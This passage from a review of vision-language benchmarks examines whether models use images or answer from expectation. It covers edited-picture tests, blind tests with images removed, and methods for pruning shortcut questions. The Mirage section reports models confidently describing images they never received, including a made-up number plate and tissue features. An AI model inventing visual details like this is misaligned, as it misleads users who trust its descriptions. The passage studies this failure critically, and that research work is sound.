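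*VLM Reality Check* compares accuracy on original and edited pictures. It reports smaller drops for newer models (6.9 points for GPT-5.2, 7.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8.8 for Claude Opus 4.6) than for GPT-4o (14.7 points). These results may be broader evidence of progress, but they don't show that a model can overcome a strong prior, because some of the edits, such as mirroring a scene or swapping the background, need not contradict anything a model learned in training.

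The figures themselves are also doubtful. The benchmark lists "Vision" versions of DeepSeek-V3 and DBRX, which are text-only models. It also reports that removing an object lowered counting accuracy by 38.7 points on average, but the largest drop it shows for any individual model, in what seems to be the same comparison, is 25.3 points. The reported improvement therefore needs confirmation from another source.

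### Does a second picture or a close-up help?

If a model misses the change because it is small or hard to notice, showing the original picture for comparison or enlarging the relevant part should help. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested both remedies with *PriVE-Bench*, a set of 1,469 altered pictures, each paired with an original. The pictures cover five domains: missing parts of objects, numbers of parts or objects, logos and patterns on fashion items, features of common objects, and brain scans.

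Each picture comes with a yes/no question, a multiple-choice question and an open-ended one. For a bird with the wrong number of wings, for example, all three questions are about how many wings are visible. A model sees the original alone, the altered picture alone, or both with neutral labels. Sun and colleagues pooled the results from all three formats, so we can't tell whether listing the options made the questions easier.

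The test makes models more likely to give the expected answer than *VLMBias* does, because its prompt first reminds them of what is usually true and reasoning was off wherever possible. Some models may have treated the reminder as a hint about the answer, so the scores probably overstate how often they would answer from expectation in ordinary use.

These are the results for six of the eight models, all from 2025. The last three columns show how much each kind of help changed accuracy on the altered pictures, in percentage points. A crop shows the relevant part, while a zoom panel adds an enlarged view beside the full picture:

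| Model | Original | Altered | Both pictures | Crop | Zoom panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | +7.8 | +4.5 | +4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | +0.7 | +10.1 | +11.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7% | 40.3% | +9.5 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.1% | 37.5% | +4.0 | −5.7 | −8.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 30.5% | +11.4 | −1.6 | −0.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.9% | 39.7% | −8.0 | −7.2 | −5.2 |

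Seeing both pictures helped seven of the eight models, but average accuracy on the counting questions rose only from 17.0% to 29.1%, far below the 83.1% for the original pictures alone. On questions about missing parts, adding the second picture lowered average accuracy by 17.4 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that the original reminds the model of the part that should be there. The model also has to keep track of which picture is which, and that could cause errors even without prior expectations.

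The close-ups test sight more directly because the researchers chose the right area in advance, so the model didn't have to find it. Close-ups helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so some of those models' errors probably came from not examining the right detail. They slightly lowered accuracy for most of the open models. With close-ups, InternVL3.5-38B gave fewer expected answers, but its share of unclear answers rose by 8.5 points and its accuracy didn't improve.

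This doesn't prove that the open models saw the change and ignored it. The worked examples in *II-Bench* showed that some models handle extra visual input poorly, which could cancel out the benefit of a close-up. Counting also requires more than a clear view, and even the most helpful close-up lowered average accuracy on the counting questions by 3.1 points.

Scores on the original pictures provide another check. Sun and colleagues copied the tumour region from one type of brain scan into another type of scan of the same slice. The models had to notice that the region didn't match its surroundings. They averaged 34.6% on the altered scans and only 53.4% on the originals, so many of them may not have understood the task well enough to have a useful expectation.

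### Answering from the picture and from knowledge

In *VLMBias*, the correct answer always comes from the picture, and general knowledge is a distraction. *Seeing or Knowing?* adds questions that models must answer from general knowledge instead. Its benchmark, *WhatIfVis*, has 3,049 items covering five kinds of conflict between the two: setting and other associations, colour, number, relative size, and weight. Some of the pictures come from *VLMBias* and from *Visual CounterFact*, a 2025 set of familiar objects with the wrong colour or size.

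One picture shows the Eiffel Tower in a desert, and the question is what surrounds it. The right answer is "desert" under the instruction "Consider only the image" and "city" under "Ignore the image". A model gets credit only if it answers correctly both times. The main scoring method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers, so a model can't lose a point by writing "sand" instead of "desert".

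Requiring correct answers under both instructions is stricter because a model can get full marks under one of them by always describing the picture, or under the other by always answering from prior knowledge. Either shortcut gives a pair accuracy of zero.

The researchers tested six small open models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families, without letting them reason first. As a comparison, they replaced each picture with a sentence stating the same unusual fact. They also fine-tuned the models, which means training them further, on 1,136 items about settings and associations. The published accuracies are enough to work out how the models' preferred answers were distributed:

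| Preferred answers under the two instructions | Picture | Sentence | Picture, after fine-tuning | Sentence, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 14.7% | 43.4% | 52.7% | 86.3% |
| Unusual answer both times | 31.0% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 7.0% |
| Usual answer both times | 54.2% | 26.1% | 35.7% | 6.6% |
| Both wrong | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Before fine-tuning, the models preferred the same answer under both instructions in about 85% of cases with pictures, which is why their pair accuracy of 14.7% is below the 25% expected from coin flips. The 14.7% is not the share of changes the models could see. When told to use the picture, they chose the answer it showed 45.7% of the time, and many of those items failed only because the models also chose that answer when told to ignore the picture.

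Models stuck with the unusual answer about equally often whether the evidence was a sentence or a picture, but they stuck with the usual answer twice as often when it was a picture. Sentences are easier because they state the answer outright and leave nothing to identify or count, so the researchers treat the sentence score as an upper limit. The gap between sentences and pictures was wider for the larger model in each of the three families.

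A model can use sentences without seeing anything, so sentences alone can't separate sight from expectation. As the study's main control, the researchers tried to redraw each picture from what remained of it at the final layer of the language model. They trained the drawing system only on ordinary photographs, so its training would not have taught it to add a fifth leg. In tests with three of the models, people who examined the redrawn animals found the altered number of legs in 93–98% of them. The models themselves got almost none of those animals right, so lost information was not the main problem. However, information that a separately trained system can recover may not be in a form that the model can easily use.

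Fine-tuning more than tripled the pair accuracy and also helped with kinds of conflict that were not in the training set. Scores for colour and settings approached 80%, but number improved much less and weight hardly at all. Some of the colour pictures come from the same earlier benchmark as much of the training set, so that test is not completely new to the model. Models may need separate training on number. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), training on simple drawings of animals with different numbers of legs raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on the *VLMBias* animals from 0% to 34.6%, with smaller and less consistent gains on other subjects.

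### Which details do models fill in?

The two newer benchmarks agree that a visible property, such as colour, is easier to report than a number. These are the *WhatIfVis* pair accuracies before fine-tuning, for the four kinds of conflict with published scores:

| Kind of conflict | Picture | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 32.8% | 49.1% |
| Setting and associations | 20.8% | 50.0% |
| Number | 2.8% | 60.4% |
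| Weight | 0.5% | 29.2% |

The models relied more on the picture than on their priors for colour and relative size, sometimes even when told to ignore the picture. One model, asked for the usual colour of a watermelon's rind, answered "red" because the rind in the picture was red. For number, weight and setting, they mostly gave the usual answer. Scores on *PriVE-Bench* show a similar split, with 53.9% on altered features of common objects and 17.0% on altered numbers. GPT-5 scored higher on the altered common objects (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%), so it did not generally overlook unusual features.

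A likely reason is that a model can read a colour from one part of the picture, while to give a number it has to find every item and keep count. Judging weight also takes inference. In one picture, a pencil outweighs a basketball on a balance scale, and the model has to see the tilt and understand what it means. When an answer takes more work, a model can quickly substitute what it expects, which is usually right because nearly every dog in a photograph has four legs.

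Models count some features more accurately than others. GPT-5 counted the pieces on an altered chessboard correctly 84.7% of the time, but the rows and columns of altered game boards only 18.2% of the time. Chess pieces are separate objects that a model can list one by one, while rows run into each other and have no obvious labels. The models in the main *VLMBias* test also did better with the stars on flags (11.8%) than with the stripes (4.5%).

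The size of the edit complicates these comparisons. A watermelon with a red rind looks wrong at a glance, while a fifth leg takes up a small part of the picture. Size may also matter in *VLMBias*, where the models scored 17.6% on shoe logos but 0.4% on car badges, which are much smaller in the frame. Some of the apparent difference between colour and number may therefore come from the size of the change. Researchers could check by showing people each picture for a fraction of a second, as Vo and colleagues did with the animals, and comparing models only on edits that people notice equally often.

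## How much of a score survives when the image is removed?

On most visual benchmarks, including those for image implication, the expected answer is often right, so a model can score points without using the picture. Answering from expectation usually fails when the picture shows something unusual, such as a dog with five legs. The simplest way to measure how many points a model can get without the picture is to withhold it. Leading models from 2025 kept a large part of their scores in such tests, but the share depends heavily on the questions and the model, and the usual calculation overstates it.

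### *CII-Bench* without the pictures

Zhang and colleagues gave the *CII-Bench* questions to three text-only language models, with the same prompts that they used for the multimodal ones. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024:

| Model | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 16.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | Text only | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek-67B | Text only | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | Text only | 32.5% |
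| Qwen-VL-Chat | Text and picture | 34.3% |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-2.5 | Text and picture | 40.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Text and picture | 49.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | Text and picture | 64.4% |

Zhang and colleagues cite DeepSeek-67B's 27.1% as proof that *CII-Bench* is "highly dependent on visual content". They don't discuss Qwen2-7B, which scored 32.5% with about a tenth of the parameters. Even so, their claim mostly holds for these three models. If Qwen2-7B could answer some questions without the image and guessed the rest at random, its score means that it could answer about 19% of them, so roughly four-fifths of the questions gave it no useful cue. A stronger language model might use cues that these three missed. Any model that responded that the image was missing, instead of choosing an option, would also have lost points, even if it could have guessed well.

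Qwen-VL-Chat scored 1.8 points higher with the pictures than Qwen2-7B did without them, a difference that could easily be chance. A score in the low thirties is therefore not evidence that a model used the pictures. It also doesn't show that Qwen-VL-Chat ignored them, because its language model is older than Qwen2-7B and may have been worse at using cues in the text.

A fairer comparison is between a multimodal model and the language model it is built on. MiniCPM-Llama3-2.5, which uses Llama-3-8B, scored 18.7 points more with the pictures than Llama-3-8B did on its own. Qwen2-VL-7B beat Qwen2-7B by 17.1 points. The extra multimodal training may account for part of these gains, so the cleanest test would be to run Qwen2-VL-7B itself without the pictures.

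Questions on some subjects seem easier to answer without the image. All three text-only models and 13 of the 18 multimodal models did best on the environment, where the text-only Qwen2-7B reached 40.7%. The options for one environmental poster include praise for industrial progress and pride in humanity's conquest of nature. Few posters carry either message, so a model could rule out both without seeing the poster. However, the 40.7% is imprecise because there are fewer than 60 questions on the environment.

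Liu and colleagues note that models can answer some benchmarks' questions without the images, but their main results for *II-Bench* don't include a test with the images removed. Such a test would be especially useful because even the weakest multimodal model, a small version of InstructBLIP (2023), scored 47.3%. That could mean that the images are easy to interpret or that the answer options make the correct one easy to guess.

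### When nobody tells the model that the image is missing

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 open-ended questions about pictures without attaching any. Models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. The paper calls a confident description of a picture the model never received a "mirage". When asked to read a number plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave a specific Texas registration. When asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and both listed features that supposedly identified the tissue.

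The team then tried two ways of withholding images from benchmark questions:

- **Mirage mode** drops the image but leaves the prompt unchanged. For *MicroVQA*, a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope images, the prompt still instructs the model to answer "based on the microscopy image" and to choose exactly one option.
- **Guess mode** adds a sentence explaining that the image is missing, and asks for a best guess with a reason.

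GPT-5.1 (2025) scored lower in guess mode than in mirage mode on all three benchmarks where Asadi and colleagues compared them. On *MMMU-Pro*, which covers 30 university subjects, the model did better in mirage mode in 23 subjects and worse in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that behaves as if it has an image can use hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. But the extra sentence in the guess-mode prompt also asks for a written reason and may make the model more cautious, which could affect the scores too. They acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism. Whatever the cause, designers who screen their questions by asking a model to guess will probably miss some that it can answer without the image.

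In mirage mode, where the images are removed, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. They were tested on six benchmarks, three medical and three on university subjects and videos.

Naming the benchmark in the prompt also raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on two medical and scientific benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models have learned how particular datasets are structured, partly through contamination. Accuracy might also have risen just because the name indicates the type of question.

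To find out how much the text alone could reveal, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from *ReXVQA*, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have learned the answers beforehand.

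The comparison favoured the model, which had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, while the radiologists had not. But training without X-rays could only help if the wording of the questions and options contained information about the answers. The result is therefore strong evidence that the benchmark has exploitable patterns, but much weaker evidence that other models rely on them.

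### Subtracting lucky guesses

The 70–80% figure overstates what the models could work out from the text, because it includes random guesses. On *MicroVQA*, GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% in mirage mode (456 of 1,042 questions) and 61.5% with the images, so it appeared to keep 71% of its accuracy without them. But if it had guessed at random among five options without the images, it would still have scored about 20% and appeared to keep a third of its accuracy. The distortion is worse with fewer options. *VQA-RAD*, another of the six benchmarks, has yes/no questions about medical scans. A model that scored 75% on those questions with the scans could appear to keep two-thirds of its accuracy by guessing at random.

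A fairer measure subtracts the chance level from both scores:

*share kept above chance = (blind score − chance) / (score with images − chance)*

With chance at 20%, GPT-5.1's share on *MicroVQA* falls from 71% to 57%. The benchmark's own paper, *MicroVQA* (2025), gives a slightly higher score for random guessing, 22.0%, which lowers the share to 55%. Asadi and colleagues published enough detail to do the same calculation for three models on three benchmarks:

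| Benchmark and model | Blind | With images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MicroVQA*, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 55% |
| *MicroVQA*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 55% |
| *MicroVQA*, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 22% |
| *MedXpertQA-MM*, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| *MedXpertQA-MM*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| *MedXpertQA-MM*, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
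| *MMMU-Pro*, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| *MMMU-Pro*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| *MMMU-Pro*, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

The average share of the score kept without images falls from 63% to 46%, which is still a lot for benchmarks meant to test vision. Gemini 3 Pro had the best scores with images and kept the smallest share on all three benchmarks. It may rely more on the images than the other models, or it may have objected more often when they were missing.

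These figures don't fit well with the paper's headline claims. To keep an average of 70% of its accuracy across all six benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro would have had to keep about 90% on the other three. Asadi and colleagues also report that, on every benchmark, every model's blind score was higher than the accuracy it gained from images. But on *MedXpertQA-MM*, a set of medical exam questions, images added 39.9 points to Gemini 3 Pro's blind score of 37.9%. The headline results may come from separate runs.

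None of the six benchmarks tests image implication or counterfactual reasoning, so their percentages don't apply here, but the correction for chance does. On *CII-Bench*, Qwen2-7B without the images scored 48% as far above chance as Qwen2-VL-7B did with them, while Llama-3-8B without the images scored 21% as far above chance as MiniCPM-Llama3-2.5 did with them. The phrase "highly dependent on visual content" fits the Llama result but overstates the dependence in the Qwen result.

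The share can vary even more between models on the same questions. On *VAGUE*, Nam and colleagues' benchmark of ambiguous remarks, GPT-4o (2024) kept 53% of its above-chance score when given only the remark, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2025) kept 9%. GPT-4o had helped write those questions, but the difference shows why one model's score without the image can't be used to estimate another's.

Even the corrected share doesn't show how many of a model's correct answers remain correct without the images, because the model may get different questions right in each condition. On *MicroVQA*, every question GPT-5.1 got right without the images could be one it also got right with them, or the overlap could be as low as 5.3% of all questions (43.8% + 61.5% − 100%). Finding the actual overlap requires comparing the two answers to each question, as *Mirage Probes* (2026) does to label individual responses.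 A model that can answer a question from the text may still use the image when it has one, and Asadi and colleagues explicitly don't claim that models never use images.

### What gives the answer away?

The DatologyAI team (2026), in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, ran 27 fairly small models without images on a large collection of existing benchmarks, to build a cleaner one called *DatBench*. They found three kinds of question that models can answer blind:

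- **World knowledge:** "How many stages are in the development of a mosquito?" The answer is four, whatever the diagram looks like.
- **Typical appearance:** "What color is the toilet?" Most toilets are white.
- **Reasoning from the text:** how many times someone writes the digit 2 in listing the numbers from 1 to 30. The answer is 13, and a picture adds nothing.

With so many models, some will be right by luck. If *M* models each guess among *N* options, the probability that at least one is correct is 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)<sup>*M*</sup>. For 27 models and four options, this is more than 99.9%, so a single correct blind answer means nothing. The team therefore discarded a multiple-choice question only if a larger number of models answered it blind, but one was enough for most open-ended questions. (B-Clean, a method from *Mirage*, removes a question as soon as any of the tested models answers it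 blind.)

More than 70% of the questions about everyday scenes in VQAv2 could be answered without the image. *C-VQA* took its photographs and original questions from VQAv2, which complicates its main comparison between accuracy on original and counterfactual questions. Suppose a model answers that a toilet is white because toilets usually are, then fails when asked what colour it would be if it matched the towels. Its accuracy would fall, but its original answer didn't show that it could identify the toilet's colour from the image. *C-VQA* uses only a selection of VQAv2's questions, so the share that models could answer without the image may be higher or lower than 70%.

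When a question asks what a cartoon implies, an option that criticizes something is often a good guess even without the image, just as "white" is a good guess for the color of a toilet. Some counterfactual questions, such as whether vegetables would be cooked if they were raw, can be answered by reasoning from the text alone.

The answer options can reveal even more about the answer than the question does. When the DatologyAI team removed the options from *AI2D*, a set of questions about school science diagrams, average accuracy fell from 77.6% to 40.5%. Lucky guesses explain only about 15 points of that drop, since a model that knew 40.5% of the answers and guessed the rest among four options would score about 55%. The options may account for the other 22 points or so by helping models rule out wrong answers or recognise a term they couldn't produce themselves, although the model that graded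 the free answers may also have rejected some correct ones. The long options in *II-Bench* may help a model even more.

*MicroVQA* argues that a question can be about an image even if a model can guess the answer without it. Its example is a photograph of a green field with the question "what color is the grass?" By contrast, "what color is the green grass?" contains its own answer, and some other questions have wrong options that are easy to rule out. The distinction is reasonable, but a correct answer of "green" still doesn't show whether the model used the image. Asking the same question about a photograph of brown grass could show this.

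How much the picture matters varies enormously between benchmarks. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout with and without images on ten sets of questions. These are the average accuracies for six of them:

| Benchmark | Subject | Blind | With images |
|---|---|---|---|
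| *MicroVQA* | Microscope images | 57% | 60% |
| *MedXpertQA-MM* | Medical exams | 41% | 43% |
| *ReXVQA* | Chest X-rays | 61% | 74% |
| *InfographicVQA* | Infographics | 34% | 88% |
| *DocVQA* | Scanned documents | 12% | 89% |
| *TextVQA* | Writing in photographs | 9% | 84% |

The individual figures are rough. 79% of GPT-5.5's replies without images were empty, and the averages count only questions that a model answered both with and without the image. Most models were also limited to 128 tokens per answer, which cut off some replies. On *MMMU-Pro*, the models averaged 10% even with the images, far below chance, so the test didn't work there. But the difference between document-reading and medical exam questions is too large to be explained by these problems.

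Images matter most when the answer is printed in the picture and least in exam questions, where the model chooses between written options that call for specialist knowledge. Image implication questions are more like exam questions because they have long options and draw heavily on general knowledge. Current models would therefore probably score fairly high without the image, but only a test could confirm this.

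Ahmed and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of why models learn to answer without looking. Training penalises a model according to how improbable it considered the right answer. If *A* is the answer, *Q* the question and *V* the image, the best model that ignores images has a higher average penalty than the best model that uses them, and the difference is:

*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

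Here *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the formula gives how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer. If 90% of the toilets in the training data are white and the rest are blue, the image can reduce uncertainty about the colour by at most 0.47 bits per question. If four colours are equally common, it can reduce it by up to 2 bits. Using the image therefore improves a model's predictions very little when the answers are predictable. Training data also rarely includes questions with a missing or mismatched image, so models get little training in pointing out the problem.

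### When the blind score is close to zero

Not every benchmark can be answered without the image. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, collected 540 images from 21 public benchmarks and kept the original question for each. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four harder questions per image. Three kinds drew on the original question or on simpler questions about the image, while the fourth drew on the image alone. All the questions require free-form answers, so chance accuracy is close to zero.

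They tested six open models without the images, and accuracy fell to between 1% and 9%. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Original questions, with image | Original questions, blind | Written from the image alone, with image | Written from the image alone, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 69.3% | 8.7% | 42.0% | 3.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B (2025) | 50.2% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 3.7% |
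| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B (2025) | 47.2% | 7.0% | 13.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision (2024) | 39.8% | 5.4% | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal (2025) | 49.8% | 5.2% | 10.0% | 3.0% |

Even on the original questions, nearly all of these models' accuracy came from the images. This is good evidence that multimodal models don't generally ignore pictures, and that a benchmark can be hard to answer blind even if it was built without elaborate precautions. It doesn't contradict the *DatBench* result, because Singla and colleagues averaged the accuracy of individual models, while the DatologyAI team looked for questions that at least some of 27 models could answer without the image. The images also include many charts and documents, for which Ahmed and colleagues found low blind scores too.

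Singla and colleagues conclude that models can't answer these questions from text alone, which goes further than their evidence. They didn't test closed models without images, partly because of the cost, and the largest model they tested that way has 11 billion parameters. Some of the wrong answers may also be refusals, which score zero just as wrong guesses do. In the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, models explicitly declined to answer 43% of the blind questions about documents and 49% of those about writing in photographs. Forcing an answer, as the prompts in mirage mode did, would show how often the models that refused could have guessed correctly.

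A low blind score also doesn't mean that a model understands the image when it can see it. On the questions written from the image alone, Phi-4 scored 3.0% without the image and only 10.0% with it. Some of its failures with the image may be due to flaws in the benchmark, since human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers Gemini proposed for these questions.

The picture itself can supply a shortcut. In the *CII-Bench* cartoon about a mass signing against waste, a model might recognise the drawing style, associate cartoons with satire and choose the critical option about waste. It would then answer correctly without understanding the joke. Its score without the picture would still be low, because the text alone might not indicate that the question is about a cartoon.

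Vo and colleagues' questions about legs have the same problem. Without a picture, a model can't tell whether "this animal" is a dog or a bird. With an ordinary photograph of a dog, it can answer "four" from prior knowledge, so its accuracy would rise sharply even if it didn't count the legs.

The blind score is even less informative for altered pictures, because the designers chose pictures for which the usual answer is wrong. A model that relied entirely on its expectations would therefore score close to zero without the image.

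Replacing the picture can reveal more than removing it. Ahmed and colleagues gave ten open models questions with a black image, a wrong image of the same kind or an unrelated one. Before any extra training, the models answered as though the image supported the question in 45–88% of cases. Another model judged the answers, and it somewhat overestimated this rate compared with human annotators. For *CII-Bench*, one could replace the cartoon about the mass signing with a different cartoon about waste. A model that still chose the option about unreasonable behaviour would be relying on the picture's subject and style, or on the options, and not on the joke in the original drawing.

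## How can designers find and remove shortcuts in a benchmark?

Withholding or swapping the picture can reveal that a benchmark has shortcuts, but designers still have to find the questions responsible and then delete them, rewrite them, or add a second picture that changes the answer. Deletion is the easiest to automate, but a strict filter discards many sound questions, and the questions it keeps tend to be ones whose most plausible answer is wrong.

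### Balanced pairs and early blind filters

In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) built VQAv2, which *C-VQA* later drew on, by adding pictures to an older dataset. For each question, they showed a worker 24 pictures similar to the original, and the worker chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new picture. As in *NaturalBench*, the same question is paired with two pictures that call for different answers.

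The workers found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions. Some of these questions have answers that rarely vary, such as the colour of a banana. The method therefore fails on some of the questions where a prior is strongest, but edited pictures, like those in *VLMBias*, can cover these cases.

The balanced pairs weakened the shortcuts but did not remove them. A text-only model scored 48.2% on the original questions and 41.4% on the balanced ones, or 43.0% after training on balanced data. It can still score by getting one item right in each pair, which would not count under pair accuracy. This helps explain why the DatologyAI team found that models could answer more than 70% of VQAv2's questions without seeing the image. With 27 models, one can guess "yes" and another "no", which makes both items in a pair look answerable.

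In 2024, two projects used text-only models to filter existing questions. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduced *MMStar*. Its designers gave 22,401 questions from six benchmarks to eight text-only models and kept those that at most two models answered correctly. They then selected 1,500 of the remaining 11,607 by hand.

*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) filtered MMMU, a set of university-level questions, by giving each question to four text-only models ten times and removing it if at least three models answered correctly more than five times. It also increased the number of options from four to ten and added a second version in which the whole question appears in a screenshot or photo. GPT-4o (May 2024 version) scored 64.7% with four options, 54.0% with ten and 49.7% on the screenshots and photos. Fewer lucky guesses explain only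 about half of the first drop, so the added wrong options probably also made the questions harder.

Both filters can drop a sound question because enough models guess it correctly by luck. With four options and independent guesses, three or more of *MMStar*'s eight models would be right about 32% of the time. The filter removed 48% of the questions, so on these assumptions about half of the discarded questions had no shortcut. The *MMMU-Pro* rule is much less likely to do this. Even if each model repeated a single guess ten times, at least three of its four models would be right by luck only about 5% of the time. But the rule keeps questions that only one or two models can reliably answer without images. It also misses questions that only later, better models can answer that way, and GPT-5.1 (2025) still answered 48% of the four-option version correctly without images.

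After the filtering, text-only models scored near or below chance on *MMStar*. GPT-4 Turbo scored 12.2%, compared with 24.6% for random guessing. The designers take the low scores as proof that the questions need the images, and suggest that refusals lowered some of them. But GPT-4 Turbo was one of the eight models used for filtering, so the designers had already removed many of the questions it could answer.

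*MMStar* also tests for contamination by comparing a multimodal model's score without images to that of its underlying language model. Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, while its language model scored 25.7%. The designers suspect that the multimodal training data contained some of the questions. However, showing the language model two worked examples raised its score to 35.1%, so about half of the gap may come from knowing the answer format.

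### The Test-set Stress-Test

A blind test measures what a model can already answer. It doesn't measure what a model could learn from regularities in the questions, such as one answer being right unusually often. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a way to measure this before a benchmark's release, called the Test-set Stress-Test:

1. Split the test questions at random into five parts.
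2. Train a text-only model on the questions, options and right answers in four of the parts.
3. Score it on the fifth part, which it hasn't seen.
4. Repeat until every part has had its turn as the fifth.
5. Compare the average with the same model's score before any of this training.

If the text contained no useful patterns, practising on four parts would not help with the fifth. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability that the model gives to the right option, and for a numerical question it depends on how close the answer is. These are the results for Qwen2-7B (2024), with GPT-4o's blind accuracy for context:

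| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on the other parts | Gain in points | GPT-4o, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7% | 42.7% | +17.9 | – |
| CV-Bench | 47.3% | 60.3% | +13.1 | 44.8% |
| Video-MME | 29.2% | 33.4% | +4.1 | 46.6% |
| MMMU | 34.2% | 33.6% | −0.7 | 52.3% |
| *MMStar* | 24.2% | 29.5% | +5.4 | – |

(Brown and colleagues calculated the gains before rounding.)

VSI-Bench, which covers distances, sizes and directions in videos of rooms, and CV-Bench, which covers counting and depth in pictures, rely on question templates, which make patterns easy to learn. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of its 42.

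MMMU has a different problem. Training on its questions barely helped Qwen2-7B, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of them without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o mostly used knowledge from its earlier training. Two other results support distinguishing this knowledge from patterns in the questions. Larger language models get higher blind scores on MMMU but not on VSI-Bench. Also, Qwen2-7B's scores on MMStar and on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions were about the same before training, so a blind test alone would not have separated the two benchmarks. Training then added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

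The result for MMMU is less certain than the others. The gain is 5.4 points instead of −0.7 when the score is whether the model's first choice is right. The model also had only about 680 MMMU questions to learn from in each round, compared with about 4,100 for VSI-Bench, and a model might need more examples to find subtle patterns. Brown and colleagues describe the gain as a lower bound because a stronger model might learn more.

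A model can learn a benchmark's patterns without training on the test answers, because other questions made with the same templates contain the same patterns. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a small open video model, on 10,000 such questions about different rooms. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, which suggests that most of the gain did not come from better spatial reasoning about the videos.

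### Pruning a benchmark and checking it against random removal

The stress test also scores each question by how well the text-only model did on it without having trained on it. *Iterative Bias Pruning* removes a batch of the highest-scoring questions, runs the stress test again on the rest, and continues until it reaches a set number or no question scores above a threshold. Repeating the test matters because deletions can create new shortcuts. If designers removed many counting questions with the answer "2", for example, "3" might become the safest guess.

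To check whether pruning works, Brown and colleagues compared it with removing the same number of questions at random. The outcome they measured was the gap between a model's scores with and without the video, which should widen if pruning removes shortcuts. These are the gaps for LLaVA-Video-7B after its training on template questions:

| Version of VSI-Bench | Questions | Blind | With video | Gap in points |
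|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,130 | 44.7% | 57.1% | 12.4 |
| Random removal | about 2,360 | – | – | 12.2–12.4 |
| Iterative pruning within each question type | about 2,360 | – | – | 14.1–14.7 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 2,362 | 32.0% | 48.7% | 16.7 |

The researchers created VSI-Bench-Debiased using rules they wrote by hand, which worked better than the automatic procedure. One rule removed questions about objects whose size was close to the average for their kind. Dishwashers, for example, average about 90 cm, with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a model can give a good answer without seeing the one in the video.

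In the random-removal control, deleting just over half of the questions left the gap unchanged, which shows that the choice of questions matters. But the rules themselves partly caused the fall in the blind score. If designers delete questions about objects of average size, the average becomes a poor guess for the objects that remain. A model trained on the remaining questions might learn a new pattern, and Brown and colleagues did not rerun the stress test to find out. The gap hardly changed for models whose blind scores were already low. The rules also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones.

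Pruning had no clear effect on MMMU. After 100 questions were removed, another model's gap went from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range that random removal produced. This would be expected if models that answer MMMU questions without the images rely on knowledge, because this pruning targets learnable patterns.

### Does B-Clean keep the right questions?

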